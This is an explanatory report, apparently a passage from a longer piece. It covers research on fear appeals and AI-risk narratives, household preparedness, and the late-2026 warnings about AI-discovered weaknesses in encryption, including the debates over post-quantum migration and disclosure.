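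Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Threatening Communication* (2013), finding that frightening people changed their behaviour only when they also felt able to respond. They used only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured what people did. This made it a more direct test of the model, but only six studies qualified. Both analyses support giving people something practical to do, though they disagree about the effect of frightening people without doing so.

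Neither analysis is much of a guide to the effects of warning people about extinction. Most research on fear appeals concerns health risks that individuals can reduce, such as smoking, and many experiments measure effects soon after people see a single message. Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted a message as successful if it moved people towards the recommended attitude or action. A message could meet that standard and still leave people sleeping badly, or less willing to believe the next warning.

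### Whether extinction stories distract people

If Pinker is right that exotic dangers crowd out familiar ones, stories about extinction might make people care less about the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting data.

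Hoes and Gilardi showed different groups news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Every group was much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

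This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, because an experiment of that size should have detected a large distraction effect. But participants read only a few headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas the public has seen such stories for years. Stories about extinction could also take up limited newspaper space and parliamentary time without changing what any individual reader cares about. To test that, researchers would have to track for several years what newspapers print and what legislators debate.

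### Distress, fatalism and violence

Fear can do harm even when the danger is real. Researchers know more about this from climate change than from AI. In 2021 Hickman, Marks and colleagues published *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it affected their daily lives, and 56 per cent agreed that humanity was doomed. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond. That fits Witte's model, although the survey cannot show whether the belief or the distress came first, and some of the distress may be a reasonable response to a serious problem.

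Fatalism can lead people to make decisions they can't easily reverse. In August 2025 Forbes reported that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She then took a job with an AI safety group, so she had not given up hope. But someone who abandons a degree or cashes in a pension loses something valuable if the disaster doesn't come.

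Violence is much rarer. The petrol-bomb attack on Altman's house was in April 2026. In November 2025, according to Wired, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat it connected with someone from Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI announced that the person had renounced non-violence, and that it had told the police and warned the companies.

These two cases can't show that warnings cause violence, because many people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. But someone who is certain that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that no lawful action can stop them, may think violence is justified. Campaigners can make this less likely by admitting how uncertain the forecasts are and giving frightened people lawful ways to help. Reporting threats, as Stop AI says it did, is more useful than condemning an attack afterwards.

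### What a household can usefully do

The best household precautions are useful whatever causes a disruption. A storm, a faulty software update and an AI-assisted attack can all stop payment cards from working.

| Precaution | What it helps with | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of water, food and medicines | Power cuts, floods, empty shops | Supplies run out or expire |
| A second bank account and some cash | A bank outage, a frozen account, a stolen card | Both accounts may depend on the same systems |
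| Software updates and two-step verification | Stolen passwords and attacks on known flaws | They can't protect a bank's or hospital's own computers |
| Contact details for neighbours, and the Priority Services Register | People who need extra help | Neighbours and suppliers may be in difficulty too |

Energy and water companies use the Priority Services Register, which is free to join, to identify customers who may need extra support, including families with children under five. Joining is probably the most useful step for anyone who can't afford to keep spare food.

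In the survey that Cavaglieri reports, 48 per cent of adults had only one current account. A second account should be with a different banking group, since brands such as Lloyds and Halifax belong to the same one. It should also have money in it and, preferably, a card on a different network. Someone who lives on an overdraft could end up paying charges on both accounts, and might do better to keep a little cash instead. An ordinary technical fault is more likely than a cyber attack to make these backups necessary, according to the BBC reporting that IBTimes UK cites.

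People with enough space could reasonably store a week's drinking water, which means another 48 litres for a household of four. New South Wales, in Australia, advises residents to plan for two weeks at home, which may suit places that floods or fires can cut off. But short disruptions are far more common than long ones, so a household is less likely to use each extra day's supplies. A reusable respirator would also be useful in a pandemic.

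Beyond that, shopping achieves very little. No cupboard holds enough food for a year-long collapse of the food supply, and nothing in it would stop a dangerous model from escaping. Someone who still wants to act could ask their MP whether the local hospital can work without its computers, or whether the country has enough respirators. Only institutions can arrange these things. The government recommends checking household supplies every six months, and most people probably don't need to think about them more often.

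## The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

On 2 December 2026, six weeks after the launch of "Be Ready", the American government and eight technology companies urged organisations to replace much of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in that encryption, but nobody would disclose them. Two days earlier Anthropic had published a different discovery, which had no practical effect on anyone's security, and many people confused the two.

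### How the encryption works

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two computers that have never been in contact can't safely send each other a secret key, because someone might intercept it. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by giving each user two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update really comes from its manufacturer. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, told Zeteo that almost all connections in digital life now use some form of encryption.

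RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on very large prime numbers. TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* explains that the public key uses the product of two primes, while the private key comes from the primes. Computers can multiply the primes easily, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product, or proved that no such method exists. The other main family, elliptic curve cryptography, relies on a different problem with the same uncertainty. Cryptographers trust both because many clever people have tried and failed to break them, but that is weaker evidence of security if AI models are better at mathematics than those people.

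A large quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles, could break both families. Existing quantum computers are too small and fragile to do so. Post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers despite its name, relies on problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer could not solve in a reasonable time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, published the first standards for it in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures.

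### From the first rumours to the lattice papers

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new results about lattices. Ten days later *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical advance was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Rumours also spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, the 55-year-old question of whether finding the answers to certain problems is much harder than checking them. If it isn't, much of today's encryption might be breakable, but Knodel points out that this would depend on how efficiently a computer could find the answers.

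Attempts to reassure people made things worse. On Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group's website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Readers therefore assumed something terrible had happened. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and his post was not an announcement.

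Anthropic made the announcement the next day, publishing four papers. One described a theoretical quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than any in use.

The 21 researchers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group found no practical break. According to their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack on the existing standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough, and that number has 302 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

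The group also expected people to improve the attack soon, but could not tell whether the improvements would ever matter for real systems. Anthropic became a little less confident in the long-term future of the lattices that NIST's standards use, and more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower but may give attackers less to exploit.

### The warnings about encryption now in use

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's most sensitive communications, told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems "currently in use", and warned that these discoveries, together with quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". The same day the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances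 in AI did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance and urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible. Some versions of their statement also listed SpaceX, but Elon Musk said he had been busy and missed the request. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal," and added that he could not give all the details yet.

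Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and were not an immediate threat to the public.

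| | The lattice papers | The weaknesses in current encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, with an unreleased Claude model | Anthropic and OpenAI separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| When the public learned of them | 30 November | 2 December, with more on 5 December |
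| Whether an attack needs a quantum computer | Yes, one far beyond anything that exists | Undisclosed |
| Published outside review | Yes, by 21 cryptographers | None |

The companies have not disclosed which systems are weak, how much computing an attack would take, or how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. Prince told one person to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography was vulnerable. The next day the Financial Times reported that the flaws did not affect RSA, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*. The statement of 5 December does not settle whether they do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) says the companies have developed software that can break certain encryption standards, which is more than either company has confirmed.

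### Markets, experts and officials

The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two American statements. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the statements addressed different questions. He says the joint statement was about whether anyone could break well-made encryption now, while the NSA was also thinking of adversaries who copy encrypted data today in the hope of reading it later. His explanation is convincing, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but the NSA signed both statements and could have explained this itself.

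On 3 December bitcoin fell to its lowest price in two years, while shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13 per cent. IonQ, which makes quantum computers, rose more than 15 per cent, although nobody had announced a better quantum computer. TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'* corrected the theory that AI had produced one. The fall in bitcoin was easier to justify. Researchers had said that the lattice papers did not threaten bitcoin, but its signatures use elliptic curves, which Prince had just told people to assume were vulnerable.

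Specialists drew conflicting conclusions from the same few facts. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency company, called the lattice papers a "nothingburger". Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, noticed that the NSA still recommended lattice-based standards and told his followers that either a laboratory had found a faster way to attack the older systems, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result after all (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026)). Nicholas DiCola of Zero Networks, a security company, thought a rumour about RSA had prompted the NSA's advice. On 3 December Knodel wrote of the lattice papers that "we are largely fine", but she did not discuss the weaknesses in current encryption.

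By 5 December officials were trying to calm people down. "The world is not ending," one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), adding that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't need to hoard food. Two days earlier a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that this was not an attack and that no data had been compromised.

### Why act before the danger is immediate

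The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for deciding when to start replacing encryption. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take, and Z the number of years until somebody can break the current encryption. If X + Y > Z, it is time to start the migration, and some of the data may already be in danger.

The rule counts how many years data must stay secret, as well as how many years migration takes, because of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which spies store encrypted data until they can read it. New encryption can't protect copies they have already taken.

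Suppose a hospital has records that must stay secret for ten years, and it needs four years to migrate. It should start migrating now if anyone might break its current encryption within 14 years.

Now suppose the break comes in 12 years, in December 2038. In that case the hospital is already late. If it starts migrating in December 2026, it finishes in December 2030. A record that it sends in November 2030, still using the old encryption, must stay secret until November 2040, but a spy who copied that record could read it almost two years too soon. Every record the hospital sends with the old encryption after December 2028 could also be read too soon. To protect them all, the hospital would have to migrate in two years instead of four, or have started two years ago.

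| Years until someone breaks the encryption (Z) | What it means for the hospital, if spies are copying its records |
|---|---|
| 20 | It could wait six years before starting |
| 14 | It must start now to protect every record |
| 12 | Records sent in the last two years of the migration become readable up to two years too soon |
| 8 | Records sent at any time during the migration, or in the two years before it, become readable up to six years too soon |

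In the last case, migration cannot protect the records that spies already have. It would still protect later ones, so it is worth doing even if it starts late.

A shop whose customers' card numbers expire within three years has less to fear, because the same four-year migration brings its total to only seven years. For an intelligence agency that must protect its sources for 30 years, the total is 34 years.

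Signatures work differently, because nobody can use a future discovery to forge a signature today. An organisation only has to replace them before the break comes. But some devices check their software updates with a method that can't be changed after manufacture. If such a device is meant to last 15 years, its owner has to either worry about a break throughout that time or replace it early. This is why the NSA told buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures now. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that new American national security equipment must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

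The weak point of Mosca's rule is that nobody knows Z. Most estimates used to depend on how quickly engineers could build a large quantum computer, and outsiders can follow some of that work. But a mathematical discovery can shorten Z overnight and in secret. AI can also make future quantum attacks easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November in which AI-assisted work made a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient. Someone who thought in October that Z was 20 years might reasonably allow for 12 in December, which would leave the hospital two years late instead of six years early.

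The rule also leaves out the expense of migration and the risk of breaking something important by rushing it. An organisation can use the rule to learn that it is late, but not to show that every system is equally urgent.

### Different advice for organisations and users

The NSA advises organisations to start by listing everywhere they use encryption, because many don't know. The quickest improvement is usually to upgrade the software that secures connections to websites. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, a change of settings is often enough. Replacing digital certificates and re-signing software with the new algorithms takes longer. Organisations should isolate and monitor any equipment they can't upgrade, and plan to replace hardware where necessary.

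Governments had already set deadlines for much of this work. In June the White House budget office told federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. A four-year migration that began in December 2026 would only just meet the first deadline. The European Union plans to protect its high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Daniel Gardham, a lecturer at the University of Surrey, told Arab News that 2035 might be soon enough for a small local bakery.

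Users have much less to do. On 3 December, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026). It advises people to keep their software up to date, use a different password for each service and turn on two-factor authentication. It also notes that there had been two separate announcements, and that one mattered much more in the short term.

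Updates matter because they deliver the new encryption that companies such as Apple and Google build into phones and browsers, and users don't have to understand it. Unique passwords stop a thief who breaks into one account from using the same password elsewhere, though they don't repair weak encryption. This advice also fits research showing that frightening messages work better when they give people something specific to do.

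The two sets of advice depend on each other. A new phone's post-quantum encryption doesn't protect a connection to a bank whose servers don't support it. Only the bank can fix that, so a worried customer can reasonably ask the bank when it will migrate.

### Disclosure and secrecy

Publishing everything had worked well in the summer. In June Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that Mythos Preview had found a better way to attack it. Anthropic published the result in July with their agreement, noting that no software in use would have to change. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process about 17 hours later, according to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*. They had already had weeks to check the mathematics, and nobody depended on the scheme.

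Open publication also exposes mistakes. On 31 July a researcher published a result that would have undermined the security of ML-KEM, ML-DSA and other lattice schemes against quantum computers. Three other researchers refuted it about two weeks later, Keyfactor reports. Only a small circle can test the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, so the public would not know if the companies were overestimating or underestimating them.

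But publishing a weakness in encryption that people use is much more dangerous than publishing one in HAWK. The usual 90 days of secrecy for a software flaw would be far too short, because a large organisation may need years to change its encryption, and attackers who had the method could use it before most of their targets were ready. The companies were therefore right to withhold their methods.

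The secret may not last, however. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Adversaries might also steal the existing findings. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that the two companies' security is at or just below level 3 on a five-level RAND scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, said that was well below what they would need against a country such as China. Anthropic conceded in August that its defences could not stop the most skilled government hackers. Secrecy gives defenders a limited amount of time, as Anthropic did when it gave them early access to Mythos Preview, but nobody knows how long this secret will last.

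Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to replace first. An organisation that knew RSA was safe could start with its elliptic curve systems. This matters less than it might, because large quantum computers would threaten both and the new standards replace both, so even a vague warning is useful.

The harder problem is how to announce a threat without explaining it. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the lattice papers in advance, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", and why outsiders like him had to tell people that major cryptocurrencies were safe (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). Knodel also blames journalists and commentators, and thinks everyone should have waited for the papers. That is good advice for commentators, but less practical for an investor or a bank that hears its encryption may have failed, because neither can tell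 from the silence whether the news is harmless or terrible.

Officials can tell people which systems are safe, who has to act and how soon without explaining how an attack works. The statement of 5 December said that the weaknesses were separate from the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. If officials and the companies had said so plainly on 2 December, they could have prevented much of the confusion without helping an attacker.

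The public also needs a reason to believe an announcement that it can't check. The two companies have given one by moving their own migration, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027. That is harder to fake than a statement, but it does not show that the weaknesses are as serious as Prince suggested. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish only their judgement of how serious the weaknesses are. Every extra reviewer makes a leak more likely, and rumours about the lattice results spread within ten days of the results reaching several outsiders. Even so, a few reviewers chosen by someone other than the companies would be worth that risk. Two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing on 30 November, which could provide some scrutiny, but they are not cryptographers.

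### What people had already prepared

The warnings would have been far more frightening if there had been no replacement for existing encryption. NIST began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and invited researchers everywhere to attack the candidates. It finished its first standards two years before the warnings, so the NSA could tell organisations what to install. Nobody had to design new encryption in a hurry, which would have made mistakes more likely.

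Migration had also begun. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, said about 70 per cent of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Browsers and cloud providers were introducing hybrid methods, which combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. But ITPro cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies were on course to have the necessary protection in time. Governments had acted mostly because of quantum computers, which still can't break the encryption, but their precautions also turned out to help against a threat from AI that few of them had planned for.

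The lattice papers could have persuaded organisations to stop moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA just as the NSA was telling them to hurry. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its assessment on the same day as the papers and recommended continuing the move, because stopping would leave people with older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. The group's secretive launch had added to the rumours, but its members' independence made its advice easier to trust than Anthropic's own reassurance.

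The group also wanted NIST to approve more alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they were slower. It encouraged hybrids and systems whose owners can replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything else, an ability NIST calls "crypto agility". Crypto agility costs money now and may seem wasteful if the first replacement lasts for decades. But an organisation that has it would need much less than four years for its next migration, so it could respond to another discovery without knowing in advance which algorithm would fail.
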